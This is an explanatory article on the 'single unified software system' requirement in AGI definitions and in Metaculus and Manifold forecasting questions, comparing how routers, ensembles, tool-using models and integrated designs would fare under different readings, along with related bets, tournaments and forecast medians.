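# The single-system requirement in AGI definitions and forecasting questions

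## What does it mean to require a single system?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that would match or surpass people across most or all cognitive tasks. A collection of good programs does not automatically qualify as AGI. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of one program that beats every human player at the board game Go and another that writes bedtime stories. The paper uses this example to explain what AGI would add to the AI of the time, when no single system could do both.

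The single-system requirement is the condition that one integrated AI system must meet every criterion of a milestone (∃s ∀c). Without it, a bundle of specialised systems could reach the milestone as long as each criterion was met by at least one of them (∀c ∃s). Any single system that meets every criterion also satisfies this looser condition, but the reverse does not hold, because a system that plays Go and another that writes stories can together cover a list that neither covers alone. The requirement appears in some definitions of AGI, in the best-known forecasting questions about AGI, and in bets modelled on those questions.

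The Go example is now slightly out of date. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an open language model, LoGos, on Go positions mixed with general reasoning in mathematics and code. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a formula rewards the model's better attempts. LoGos picked an acceptable move, meaning one of the candidates listed by the strong Go engine KataGo, in 88.6% of 1,000 test positions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest other general-purpose model they tried, scored 34.3%, and a specialised program that imitates top amateurs and professionals scored 87.8%. These figures measure sensible play more than winning. LoGos also did well on mathematics and coding tests. Ma and colleagues put it level with professionals, which is still short of beating everyone, and they did not test it on stories.

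### Narrow and general

Narrow AI is competent only at well-defined tasks, while general AI would be competent across domains, including at problems its developers never prepared it for. Cuéllar and colleagues measure depth at one task separately from breadth across tasks. They call a system "competent" at a task if it outperforms more than half of people, "expert" above 90%, "virtuoso" above 99%, and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. On this scale, AlphaGo is superhuman at Go and not competent at anything else.

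Breadth is hard to test directly, so people who want a checkable milestone usually list specific tasks, such as passing a conversation test, reaching a certain exam score, and learning a particular video game. But different narrow programs can each complete one of the tasks, so the whole list can be finished without anyone having built anything general. The single-system requirement prevents this by making one system complete every task, provided that people can agree on what counts as one system.

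### How a forecasting question works

On Metaculus, the online platform that hosts the best-known AGI questions, a question's author writes resolution criteria that state what must happen for the event to count, and moderators help edit the wording. Metaculus compares these criteria to a legal contract because forecasters accept in advance that the text will determine their scores. The criteria take precedence over any conflicting background material on the same page. For a "when" question, each forecaster enters a probability distribution over possible dates and can revise it as news comes in.

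Metaculus then combines the entries into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In the platform's example, three people put the chance of an event at 80%, 60% and 20%, and the community prediction is the middle value, 60%. It would still be 60% if the lowest forecast were 1%. When the person at 60% withdraws, it drops to 50%, midway between the other two.

Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has been open on Metaculus since 18 January 2020 and can stay open until 2200. In October 2026, its median was 3 September 2027, from about 1,800 forecasters, and the median for a harder companion question on the first "general" AI system was 8 November 2030. A year earlier, the medians were 17 October 2027 and June 2033. These are forecasts of when something will meet each question's written criteria, so two people who expect the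 same developments in AI labs may enter different dates if one reads "one system" loosely and the other reads it strictly.

Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question, which means issuing the ruling that settles it. Instead of picking an answer, they can resolve the question as Ambiguous when the facts remain unclear, or annul it when the facts are clear but the question is not. "Will OpenAI claim GPT-5 is AGI within 30 days after its release?" was easy to resolve as No because it required only a look at OpenAI's public statements. A single-system requirement is harder to apply. Suppose a product passes every test on the list, and its maker publishes exactly how it combines several models. People could know all the facts and still disagree over whether the product is one system. In Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an early version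 of the question, the author said that he and two AI experts of his choosing would settle such disputes by majority vote.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus text, including the phrase "single unified software system", and resolves by the same criteria. Manifold is a prediction market where traders use play money to buy shares in an outcome, whereas Metaculus forecasters enter probabilities. In another Manifold market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader put 500 units on NO and gave two reasons, an Atari game on the list and the "unified system" requirement. At least one forecaster therefore treated the requirement as an obstacle in its own right.

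### One request, five builds

Suppose a student photographs a page from a mathematics exam and types "solve this exam page and explain the answer". At least five kinds of product could handle the request. The examples below are hypothetical and simplified, and each joins its parts in a different way.

The simplest single system is one model, meaning one trained network with one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Software converts the photograph and the typed words into tokens, small pieces of text or image in numerical form, and puts them in the model's context, which is everything the network can draw on as it computes its next token. The network produces the solution token by token, then the explanation, with its own working still in the context. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes an early model of this type, Gato, which captioned images, chatted,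 played Atari games and stacked blocks with a robot arm. It did all this with the same 1.2 billion weights, because Reed and colleagues had turned words, image patches, button presses and joint movements into a single stream of tokens. On over 450 of 604 tasks, Gato scored more than half of what a task-specific expert scored. Reed and colleagues trained it largely on the recorded behaviour of specialist agents that each knew one environment, but Gato ran without those agents.

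Even when a single network produces both the solution and the explanation, the explanation can be worse. Strong amateur players who checked a sample of LoGos's responses judged 96.5% of the moves correct but only 55.6% of the explanations, though many of the other explanations were vague rather than plainly wrong.

The model could also be given a code interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The model reads the exam page and writes a few lines of code instead of doing a long calculation itself. This is a tool call, a request to run something outside the model. The surrounding software runs the code and places the result in the model's context as text, and the model writes the explanation around it. There is still one set of learned weights and one conversation, but the arithmetic was done by ordinary software that has no learned weights and received only the code, not the exam page.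 Retrieval works the same way, except that it returns stored text, such as a page from a textbook.

A harness, which some writers call a scaffold, is the software that feeds a model its inputs, manages its context and carries out its actions. The system is everything that produces the answer, including the model, the harness and any tools and memory. Developers treat these parts as separate products. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the announcement of the company's current flagship model, lists the model and an update to "the Codex harness" as separate items. In Codex, according to OpenAI, Astra can keep notes when its context fills up and search earlier parts of the session, so some of the system's records are stored outside the network. The model can also add tools and notes of its own. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an analysis of the model's play on a set of unfamiliar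 games, describes custom tools that Astra built and strategy notes that it chose to carry forward.

A product with a router might have three models behind one text box: one for mathematics, one for prose and one for everything else. The router reads each request and sends it to one of them. The exam page goes to the mathematics model, which solves and explains it while the other two stay idle. If the student then asks why the fourth step was necessary, the router may pick the prose model, which can explain the mathematics model's working only if the software passes along the earlier conversation.

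Despite its name, a mixture of experts is a single model, trained as a whole, that uses only some of its internal parts (the "experts") for each token. In the usual design, no expert could answer the exam page alone.

In an ensemble, all three models answer the same page, and a judge, which may be a simple rule or another model, picks or merges their answers. The combination can do better than any member. Suppose the page has three questions, and model A gets questions 1 and 2 right, model B gets 2 and 3, and model C gets 1 and 3. Each model scores two out of three, but a majority vote on each question gets all three right. Asking the ensemble to explain its answers is awkward because no single model produced the whole page. The judge must either combine reasoning from models that disagreed with each other or write a new explanation for answers it did not work out.

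Last, the student could use three separate products: an app that turns photographs into text, a mathematics solver and a chatbot. The student chooses which to open, copies the text from the app into the solver, then pastes the solution into the chatbot and asks for an explanation. This is the simplest form of a bundle. The student does the router's work, and the products share no information except what the student carries between them.

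| Build | Weights | Context | Interface | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | One set | One | One | One network, as a whole |
| One model with a code interpreter | One set; the interpreter has none | One; the interpreter receives only code | One | The model only |
| Router over three models | Three sets, one in use per request | Common only if the software passes the conversation on | One | Usually separate |
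| Ensemble with a judge | Three sets, plus the judge's if it is a model | Same page for each; the judge receives the answers | One | Usually separate |
| Three products | A separate set for each | Only what the student copies across | Three | Separate |

### Where one system ends

Which systems qualify depends on which column of the table is used as the test. If a single system means one set of learned weights, the lone model qualifies, the model with an interpreter probably does, and the router and the ensemble do not. If one interface is enough, everything qualifies except the three products. Under a test based on context, the router's status would depend on a software setting that determines whether the conversation is sent with the request.

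Research on Go shows how fine these distinctions can become. Ma and colleagues used KataGo to annotate about 10 million positions and trained a single network on the results that plays without KataGo's help. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) describes systems that keep a Go specialist alongside the language model. In one version, the language model receives KataGo's top moves as text. In the other, it receives the specialist's latent state, the numbers inside the network before they become a move. The task was to predict which move a human player of a given rank would make. With a language model of 14 billion weights, the text version matched the human move 36% of the time for a mid-level amateur rank and 39% for a stronger one, while the latent-state version reached 48% and 50%. A latent-state version with only 8 billion weights also beat the larger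 text version, so the gain came from the connection and not from a bigger language model.

Both arrangements contain a language model and a Go specialist. One looks like two programs exchanging messages, while the other connects the networks internally, where a user can't see the connection. Anyone who applies a single-system requirement has to decide whether that difference matters, and therefore what counts as one system.

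## What do the forecasting questions say, word for word?

Each of the two best-known Metaculus questions defines an "AI system" as "a single unified software system" that meets four criteria, lists the criteria, and then explains the word "unified". Anthony wrote question 3479, on weakly general AI. The harder companion, question 5121, is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), which opened seven months later, on 23 August 2020.

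### Four criteria each

| 3479, weakly general AI | 5121, general AI |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Score at least 90% on a robust Winograd Schema Challenge | Average at least 90% across the subjects of a question-and-answer dataset (MMLU) |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, from images of the pages | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level coding problems in the APPS benchmark, with one answer per problem |
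| Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms, with under 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car, or something equivalent, from written instructions |

In a Turing test, a judge holds a conversation and tries to tell a machine from a person. The Loebner Prize was a chatbot contest that offered a silver prize for fooling the judges in text alone. Winograd schemas are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In "The book would not go on the shelf because it was too tall", "it" means the book, but if "tall" becomes "low", "it" means the shelf. The SAT is an admissions exam for American colleges, and a score of 600 was at the 75th percentile in 2016. For the Atari game, the system gets only the picture on the screen and the standard controls.

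The criteria in 5121 follow the same idea but are harder, and they add a robotics task. The Turing test is adversarial, meaning the judges must ask difficult questions designed to favour the human participants and expose the machine. One successful test is enough if Metaculus' administrators think it was well designed. MMLU is a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. The APPS criterion requires "top-1" accuracy, so the system can't submit several programs for a problem and get credit for the best one. The car is a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, and the system may be "equipped with appropriate actuators", so people can supply the arms and hands, and only the software has to be unified.

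The two questions also compare the machine with people in different ways. In 3479, a typical college-educated person could easily do everything on the list. In 5121, the tasks are "all completable by at least some humans", which doesn't require the same person to complete them all. A chemist could answer the chemistry questions, a programmer could solve the coding problems, and a hobbyist could build the Ferrari, but a single AI system must do all of these.

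### What "unified" means

The explanation of "unified" is nearly the same in both questions. In Metaculus' early text of 3479, a system is unified if its parts are joined closely enough that it can talk about its own work. It could, "for example", explain an answer in the exam or the Winograd test, or say how a game is going and name the objects on the screen. The text of 5121, as copied on Manifold, has a Q&A task instead of the exam and the model car assembly instead of the game.

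The author then explains in brackets that the provision is meant less to add a capability of "introspection" than to exclude a system "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks like the above". The author wants "a single system applicable to many problems".

These two sentences contain two different tests. The behaviour test is whether the system can talk about its own work while doing the listed tasks. Anyone with access to the product can try this by typing "why did you choose answer C?". The construction test is about how people built the system. Checking it requires knowledge of the parts and how they fit together, which a company may not publish.

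A system can pass the behaviour test and fail the construction test. Suppose a company takes four specialist programs, one for each criterion in 3479, and adds a language model to describe what they do. During play, the game program sends the language model a record every second of the room number, the objects on the screen and the number of keys collected. If someone asks how the game is going, the language model turns the latest record into a sentence: "I'm in the sixth room, there's a skull on the left, and I have one key." The product has reported its progress and identified objects, and it could explain an exam answer in the same way if the mathematics program passed on its working. But it is clearly a set of sub-systems specialised to the listed tasks.

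The opposite case is a single network trained on all four tasks together, in the style of Gato, that can produce only button presses during a game and only final answers during an exam. It wasn't cobbled together from specialized systems, but it can't explain an answer or report on its play, so on a literal reading it isn't unified.

| | Passes the construction test | Fails the construction test |
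|---|---|---|
| Passes the behaviour test | One model that does the tasks and discusses them | Specialist programs with a narrator |
| Fails the behaviour test | One network that does the tasks silently | Separate programs with nothing to connect them |

The text gives no rule for the two mixed cases. The sentence about behaviour comes first and is worded as a definition ("By 'unified' we mean"), which favours the narrator. The sentence in brackets gives the definition's purpose, which favours the silent network. The second reading seems stronger, because the author presents the explanations as examples of integration and says that introspection isn't the point. On that reading, good behaviour is evidence of a unified build, but the evidence is weak once companies know how to add a narrator.

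"For example" and "or" mean that a system probably doesn't have to do everything listed, so one that explains its exam answers might qualify even if it says nothing while playing the game. "Simply" leaves room for a product that has several parts but is more than a collection of them. "Specialized to tasks like the above" excludes a part built to solve Winograd schemas or play Montezuma's Revenge, but it less clearly excludes a part with a general job, such as turning images into tokens for the rest of the system.

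The clause also sets no standard for how good an explanation has to be, so it's unclear whether a vague or mistaken one counts. LoGos, the language model that plays Go, chose correct moves far more often than it explained them correctly. The explanation doesn't have to describe the computation that produced the answer either, so the narrator could invent a plausible reason for a move and a listener might never notice.

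The Atari criterion adds another complication because the system has to *learn* the game. A general model that starts with no special ability at Montezuma's Revenge could spend its 100 hours writing and training a small program that plays it. The result would contain a sub-system specialised to a listed task, but the general model would have made it itself. The clause seems to have been written with human engineers in mind, and it doesn't cover this case.

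### Who decides

Question 3479 ordinarily resolves when someone directly demonstrates a system that meets the criteria, or when developers make a "confident credible statement" that their existing system can meet them. If people disagree over whether a system qualifies, the question's author votes alongside two AI experts he chooses, so his own reading of "unified" could carry a good deal of weight.

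Manifold's copy of 5121 has a slightly different procedure. It resolves by whichever comes first: a demonstration, a statement by the developers, or a majority vote of a "special committee" with the same kind of membership. The vote in 3479 settles a dispute, but the committee in 5121 could decide that a system qualifies even if nobody had run all four tests in public and its developers had made no statement.

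The developers' route does not fit well with the single-system requirement. The word "unified" is in the definition of an AI system, not in the four numbered criteria, so a company could truthfully announce that its product passes all four tests without saying how many models it contains. A careful ruling would also need that information.

In both questions, the resolution date is the day when someone first publicly described the qualifying system and its capabilities. A long argument about whether a product is one system would delay the ruling but wouldn't change that date.

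### How the wording changed

In Metaculus' early text, Question 3479 asked in its title about the first "Artificial General Intelligence system" and defined "an artificial general intelligence". It did not originally mention weakly general AI. The author conceded that AGI is hard to define, and wrote that his definition, based on established benchmarks, set "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than a separate question about parity between human and machine intelligence.

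By March 2023, the title had changed to "weakly general AI system", the defined term had become "AI system", and the passage about the lower bar had been removed. These changes appear in a mirror copy filed as Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), although its text is that of the Metaculus question. The title probably changed before November 2022, because forecasters in a tournament that ended that October were already calling it the "Weak AGI" question. The new title describes the contents better. Someone who saw only the old one could easily have taken the median as a forecast of human-level AI, but the list required a good SAT score and playing an Atari game.

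The March 2023 copy still allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data, along with any amount of other mathematics that was arguably distinct from the SAT. A developer would struggle to show that a model trained on much of the public internet had met this limit. Metaculus has since dropped it, which removed an obstacle unrelated to unity. The explanation of "unified" in the March 2023 copy matched the early text word for word.

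The main known change to 5121 is that Metaculus removed the minimum score for each MMLU subject, at some point between May 2024 and 15 March 2026. Manifold's copy of the question requires an average of 90% and at least 75% in every subject. A blog post saved by Longterm Wiki, a reference site that keeps copies of pages it cites, quotes both conditions. The post dates from May 2024 or later, because it discusses GPT-4o, which OpenAI released that month. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a copy of the question from 15 March 2026, has only the 90% average.

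The minimum had made it harder for a system to qualify with a gap in its knowledge. Suppose a system scores 91% in 56 of the 57 subjects and 34% in the last one, which is only a little better than guessing among four options. Its average is exactly 90%:

(56 × 91 + 34) / 57 = 90

A system with a gap in one subject would have failed under the old text but can meet the new criterion. A bundle of systems could have filled that gap by adding a specialist in the subject, so the old minimum was hardest to meet when combined with the single-system requirement. Metaculus relaxed the requirement for even performance across subjects, but the March 2026 copy still required "a single unified software system".

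### The latest medians

On 26 October 2026, Metaculus listed both questions as open, with their titles unchanged. The middle half of the combined forecast ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 for question 3479, and from 26 March 2028 to October 2036 for question 5121.

The first of these ranges began a month before the date of the list, so forecasters together put about a quarter of their probability on a qualifying system already being public. The backdating rule makes this possible. Some of that probability may also come from people who entered a forecast long ago and haven't revised it.

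The medians have moved in both directions. Metaculus' median for question 5121 was 4 April 2030 in February 2025 and June 2033 by November. A later figure for question 3479 appears beside an unrelated Metaculus question, *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?*, in a copy from June 2026.

| Date | Median for 3479 | Median for 5121 |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 22 February 2025 | | 4 April 2030 |
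| 9 August 2025 | | July 2032 |
| 4 November 2025 | 10 November 2027 | June 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| 5 June 2026 | 30 May 2028 | |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

Between July and October 2026, the median for question 3479 moved almost a year earlier, and the median for 5121 moved about two years earlier. The removal of the MMLU minimum can't explain this, since it happened by March. The removal made the written criteria for 5121 easier to meet, but the median moved by only nine months between November 2025 and March 2026, and many other events could account for that.

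The two medians are now a little over three years apart. Both questions have essentially the same single-system clause, so the gap mostly reflects the other criteria, especially the robot and the harder Turing test. It isn't an estimate of any delay caused by the single-system requirement.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on existential risk in 2022. According to an account Hadshar wrote with the institute, 80 superforecasters (people with a strong record in earlier tournaments) and 89 experts took part. They worked in teams and had incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

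One question asked when the "first unified AI system meeting all of the following criteria" would be trained, tested and publicly known. "Unified" and "all" make this a single-system question. Its four criteria come from the two Metaculus lists: a two-hour adversarial Turing test, high competency at answering questions in diverse fields, high competency on the APPS coding problems, and the ability to learn Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours. None of them involves a robot. The question as Hadshar prints it includes no explanation of "unified", so a forecaster would have had to decide whether a set of specialist systems with a narrator counted.

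The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. On the day the tournament closed, the Metaculus medians were 2028 for the weak question and 2040 for the strong one. All three questions required a single system. The superforecasters' median was twenty years later than Metaculus's for the strong question, even though the strong question's requirements included a robot, so the choice of forecasters mattered at least as much as the wording. Only 32 to 34 superforecasters and 23 or 24 experts answered the tournament question.

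Another question in the tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. This replaces the list with one person's judgement, so a collection of specialist systems would count if Bostrom thought it was enough. The superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that he would affirm this by 2050, and the experts gave 45.5%.

After the tournament, the institute asked participants about AGI, defined as any scenario in which "cheap AI systems are fully substitutable for human labor", or in which AI brings about a comparably profound transformation. A collection of systems could meet this definition, since "systems" is plural and no single one has to do every job. The median chance by 2070 was 13% among superforecasters and 25% among experts. This milestone looked much more distant than the tournament's single-system one, for which the superforecasters' median was 2060. Replacing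 all human labour is far harder than passing four tests. The comparison is rough, since the survey offered no incentives and had more respondents, but it shows that a milestone requiring a "unified" system isn't necessarily harder than one that allows several.

Two other definitions in Hadshar's account differ on whether a single system is required. The forecasting group Samotsvety predicted when someone would develop "a system capable of passing the adversarial Turing test" against a person in the top 5% who can consult experts. The judge must face one system, but the definition doesn't restrict how it is built. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who estimated how much computing power transformative AI would need, defined it as a program or "collection of computer programs" with an impact at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution.

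### Panels and announcements

Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether anyone will be able to score AGI forecasts, summarises the definition used by the institute's more recent expert panel, LEAP, as surpassing a top-10% expert at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person costs. The definition includes no Turing test or game, and none of those conditions requires a single system. Separate AI systems for law, accounting and a few thousand other fields could together cover the 90%, as long as each was good and cheap enough. The panel's median forecast was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100.

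Lee compares this with the *State of AI Report 2026* by the investor Nathan Benaich, which ends its predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027" and gives no definition. The report grades its own predictions a year later, and when a prediction has several conditions, all of them count, not just the easiest. That rule doesn't help with "AGI 2027", which has no stated conditions. If a company put several specialist systems behind one text box in 2027, readers couldn't tell from the prediction whether it had come true.

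Some questions avoid the single-system issue by asking only whether a company will announce AGI. In October 2025, Metaculus listed "Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?" with a 1% chance. The question would resolve the same way whether the lab made the claim about one model or twenty. Another question, on whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 is AGI, is a little narrower because it names a product, but it also sets no condition on what the product is made of.

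The Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* is based on the Metaculus question and cites its forecast at the time, which was 18 October 2025. But it resolves YES if "industry experts" agree that the milestone has been reached. The trader who bet against it because of the "unified system" requirement assumed that the experts would follow the Metaculus text, but they might have used a looser idea of weak AGI. Another commenter refused to bet because they thought industry experts were biased.

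### Bets between individuals

The terms of private bets vary just as much. In 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the futurist Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. The judges interview the computer as one contestant, but it may contain any kind of non-biological technology. Several systems could therefore enter together, as long as they answer the judges as one contestant.

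In 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks range from understanding a film to making major scientific discoveries. The bet's terms refer to AI systems in the plural, so on a plain reading different systems could do different tasks.

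In 2022, the researcher Matthew Barnett and a colleague offered bets to people who expected AGI soon. Some of their conditions were benchmark scores, which either a model or an ensemble of models could achieve. The Metaculus clause instead leaves whether an ensemble counts to a vote.

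## Which definitions of AGI demand one system, and which would accept a collection?

Most published definitions of AGI have nothing like the Metaculus note about systems "cobbled together" from specialised parts. If they settle whether a collection would count, they usually do so through the noun they use for the thing that has to be general. That noun may be singular ("an agent", "a software program", "an AI") or plural ("systems", "machines"). Some authors plainly chose it with care, but others probably never considered collections, so a plural noun alone is not strong evidence that a definition would accept one.

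### One agent, one program

The most formal definition scores a single agent. Legg and Hutter (2007) state it informally in *Universal Intelligence* as "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An environment can be a game, a puzzle, an exam or almost anything else the agent can interact with in turns. On each turn, the agent receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, then chooses an action. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. A more capable agent would also keep track of the results and change its guess if the coins turned out to be biased.

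Legg and Hutter write the agent as π, a policy that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. Its universal intelligence is a sum over every computable environment μ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces the environment. An environment with a five-bit program gets a weight of 1/32, and each further bit halves the weight. Legg and Hutter justify this preference for simple environments with Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. No general method exists for computing K, so the formula works as a definition but not as a practical test.

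The definition requires a single system because the same π appears in every term of the sum. Suppose only two environments mattered, a game with weight 1/4 and an exam with weight 1/8. Agent A has an expected reward of 0.9 in the game and 0.1 in the exam, and Agent B has the reverse.

Agent A: 0.9/4 + 0.1/8 = 0.2375

Agent B: 0.1/4 + 0.9/8 = 0.1375

The better agent in each environment: 0.9/4 + 0.9/8 = 0.3375

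Neither agent scores 0.3375 on its own. The pair gets that score only if someone outside sends A to the game and B to the exam. An agent C that contained both could come close, but it would have to work out from its observations which environment it was in, and any reward it lost while doing so would lower its score. A bundle therefore has no universal intelligence of its own unless something inside it chooses which agent to use.

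Legg and Hutter set no conditions on how C is built. How an agent arrives at its actions "is left open", and π could even be "a human pushing buttons on a keyboard". The student who carried an exam page between three separate products would also count as an agent if π included the student's decisions.

Pennachin and Goertzel (2007) describe the goal of AGI as "a software program" that solves complex problems in many domains and controls itself. Their chapter opens *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the book from which AGI took its name as a research field. They list five abilities that such a program should have, including learning from its environment, getting better at new types of problem with experience, and using general and specialised capabilities "together, in a unified way".

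This account allows specialised parts. Pennachin and Goertzel guess that any AGI with limited resources will have them, as people do. But they call a modular system "not workable" if its modules come from different traditions of AI, because the traditions differ too much. The parts need a common way of representing knowledge, and in their own project, Novamente, Pennachin and Goertzel had to reinvent most of the ideas they borrowed. Agent C would satisfy Legg and Hutter's definition just by switching between A and B, but it would probably fail Pennachin and Goertzel's, because A never uses B's knowledge.

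Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded Metaculus, also defines AGI as a single system, but for a different reason. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI as the intersection of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, where intelligence means competence at cognitive tasks. It describes the AI of the time as highly capable but narrow, general but in need of constant human oversight, or autonomous but limited in scope. Three such systems would together have all three properties but wouldn't be AGI, because in his definition a machine needs the combination to replace a person outright. As the alternative to AGI, Aguirre recommends something like a bundle, in which people combine powerful tools into larger systems and continue to oversee them.

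In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, describe AGI as "an AI system" at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The paper grades performance with the same levels that Cuéllar and colleagues use, from competent to superhuman, and treats generality as a separate dimension. A competent AGI must match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, though it may be far better at some. Morris and colleagues want AGI to be judged by its capabilities, not the processes behind them, so a router over several models could pass if it performed well enough. They discuss tools mainly in terms of whether the humans in the comparison should have them. That may depend on the task, since comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has no modern safety aids wouldn't be very informative.

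### What "general" adds

Some definitions exclude bundles without explicitly requiring a single system. Wang and Goertzel, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2012 book on the theory of AGI, describe intelligence as a "general-purpose capability" that includes "the ability to broadly generalize to fundamentally new areas". A fixed set of specialists can cover any list of areas that people write in advance, but not an area that nobody planned for. It would need a member that could learn the new area, and that member would have most of the capability that the definition requires.

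Wang's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), an online overview last updated in February 2026, distinguishes systems that can solve every problem humans can solve from systems that have "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". A large enough collection of systems could meet the first description, at least for the problems that people solve today. Solving many problems wouldn't show that the collection meets the second, which is about the ability to learn. Wang also notes that researchers have no consensus on the definition of AGI, and that some of them consider it already achieved.

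Pei Wang, a computer scientist who has worked on general-purpose AI since the 1990s, argues in *From NARS to a Thinking Machine* that a system's intelligence should be judged by "what it can learn to do" rather than by what it can already do. On that view, a perfect score on all four Metaculus criteria would be only indirect evidence of intelligence. The Atari criterion comes closest to testing it directly because the system has to learn the game.

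### Machines in the plural

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This could mean that each system must outperform humans at most of this work, which would make AGI a single-system milestone despite the plural "systems". It could also mean that the systems only have to do so between them, in which case a large set of specialists would be enough.

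The definition doesn't settle which reading is right. The first follows the normal use of a plural in a definition. The second fits the emphasis on economic output, since an employer who can automate the whole office cares little how many systems it takes. "Highly autonomous" would still exclude a bundle that needs a person to carry work from one system to the next.

The AI Impacts survey more clearly accepts a collection of systems. AI Impacts, a research group, asks AI researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It calls this milestone high-level machine intelligence, and people often quote the answers as forecasts of AGI. "Unaided" rules out human help with a task, but a different machine could do each one, so the machine that drafts contracts doesn't also have to lay bricks. A respondent who expects thousands of excellent specialized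 machines but no general one could consistently give an early date here and a late one on Metaculus.

Definitions of transformative AI are based on its effects. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy defined it as AI that precipitates a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Any AI that causes such a transition qualifies, whether it is one system or many. Ajeya Cotra's later definition makes this explicit by including a "collection of computer programs". These definitions suit people who want to know when the world will change, but they are poor guides to what AI systems people will have built by then.

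### Three ways to join two abilities

Even when a definition requires one system, that system's parts could be more or less closely integrated. *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning* (Wang, 2021) distinguishes three strategies for building a system that needs more than one ability, using the example of a machine that must both reason from what it knows and learn from experience.

A hybrid design links existing techniques for reasoning and learning. Wang's example is IBM's Watson, the question-answering system that won *Jeopardy!*. He writes that hybrids do well in special applications because engineers can arrange the techniques to suit the task. They have a much harder time making the techniques work together in situations nobody anticipated. In the Emerj interview *Putting the Horse Before the Cart*, Wang put the odds against separately built parts working together at 9.99 in 10, but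 added that nobody had proved it impossible.

In an integrated design, engineers start from the whole and design the modules to work together. Soar, a long-running model of human cognition, has a module that reasons with "if this, then that" rules. A second module learns through "chunking", which turns the results of that reasoning into new rules for the first module to use. For example, when Soar works through several steps to find that a move leads nowhere, chunking can store the result as a rule, and the reasoning module can apply it directly the next time.

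A unified design uses one technique for both abilities. Wang's system, NARS, stores beliefs in the form "bird → animal", meaning that a bird is a kind of animal, and attaches a measure of evidence to each. Suppose NARS already stores "robin → bird" and "robin → singer". Its induction rule derives "bird → singer", with robins as the only evidence. Wang defines a belief's frequency as the share of the evidence that supports it, and its confidence as w/(w + 1), where w is the total amount of evidence. If robins count as one piece of evidence, the new belief has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 1/2.

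Wrens and blackbirds then add two supporting pieces, and penguins add one against:

Frequency: 3/4 = 0.75

Confidence: 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8

The system has drawn a conclusion and learned from experience in the same steps, and there is no separate learning module to point to.

All three designs differ from a bundle because something in the finished machine connects the parts. The phrase "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems" in the Metaculus questions seems to be aimed at hybrids and would probably not exclude an integrated system such as Soar. If "unified" had Wang's meaning, Soar would fail. That rule would be very strict, and perhaps unstable because designs change. Soar had a single learning mechanism for many years before its developers added several others. *Competing Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, which takes inspiration from Wang, uses this history to illustrate its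 argument that systems with several principles are the more promising route to AGI.

A unified design can also use other software. When NARS carries out an operation, a device or program outside the reasoning system usually performs it. Wang told the Emerj interviewer that a system can use other technologies as long as they remain secondary to the core. A table of AGI projects in his overview lists ChatGPT as unified, Soar as integrated and none as hybrid. "Unified" fairly describes the network in ChatGPT, but it less clearly describes the product, which adds a harness and tools.

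### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as "an AI" whose range and level of mental skill at least equal those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, the paper uses ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists derived from over a century of test results. Each ability contributes up to 10 percentage points to a total score, and 100% means AGI.

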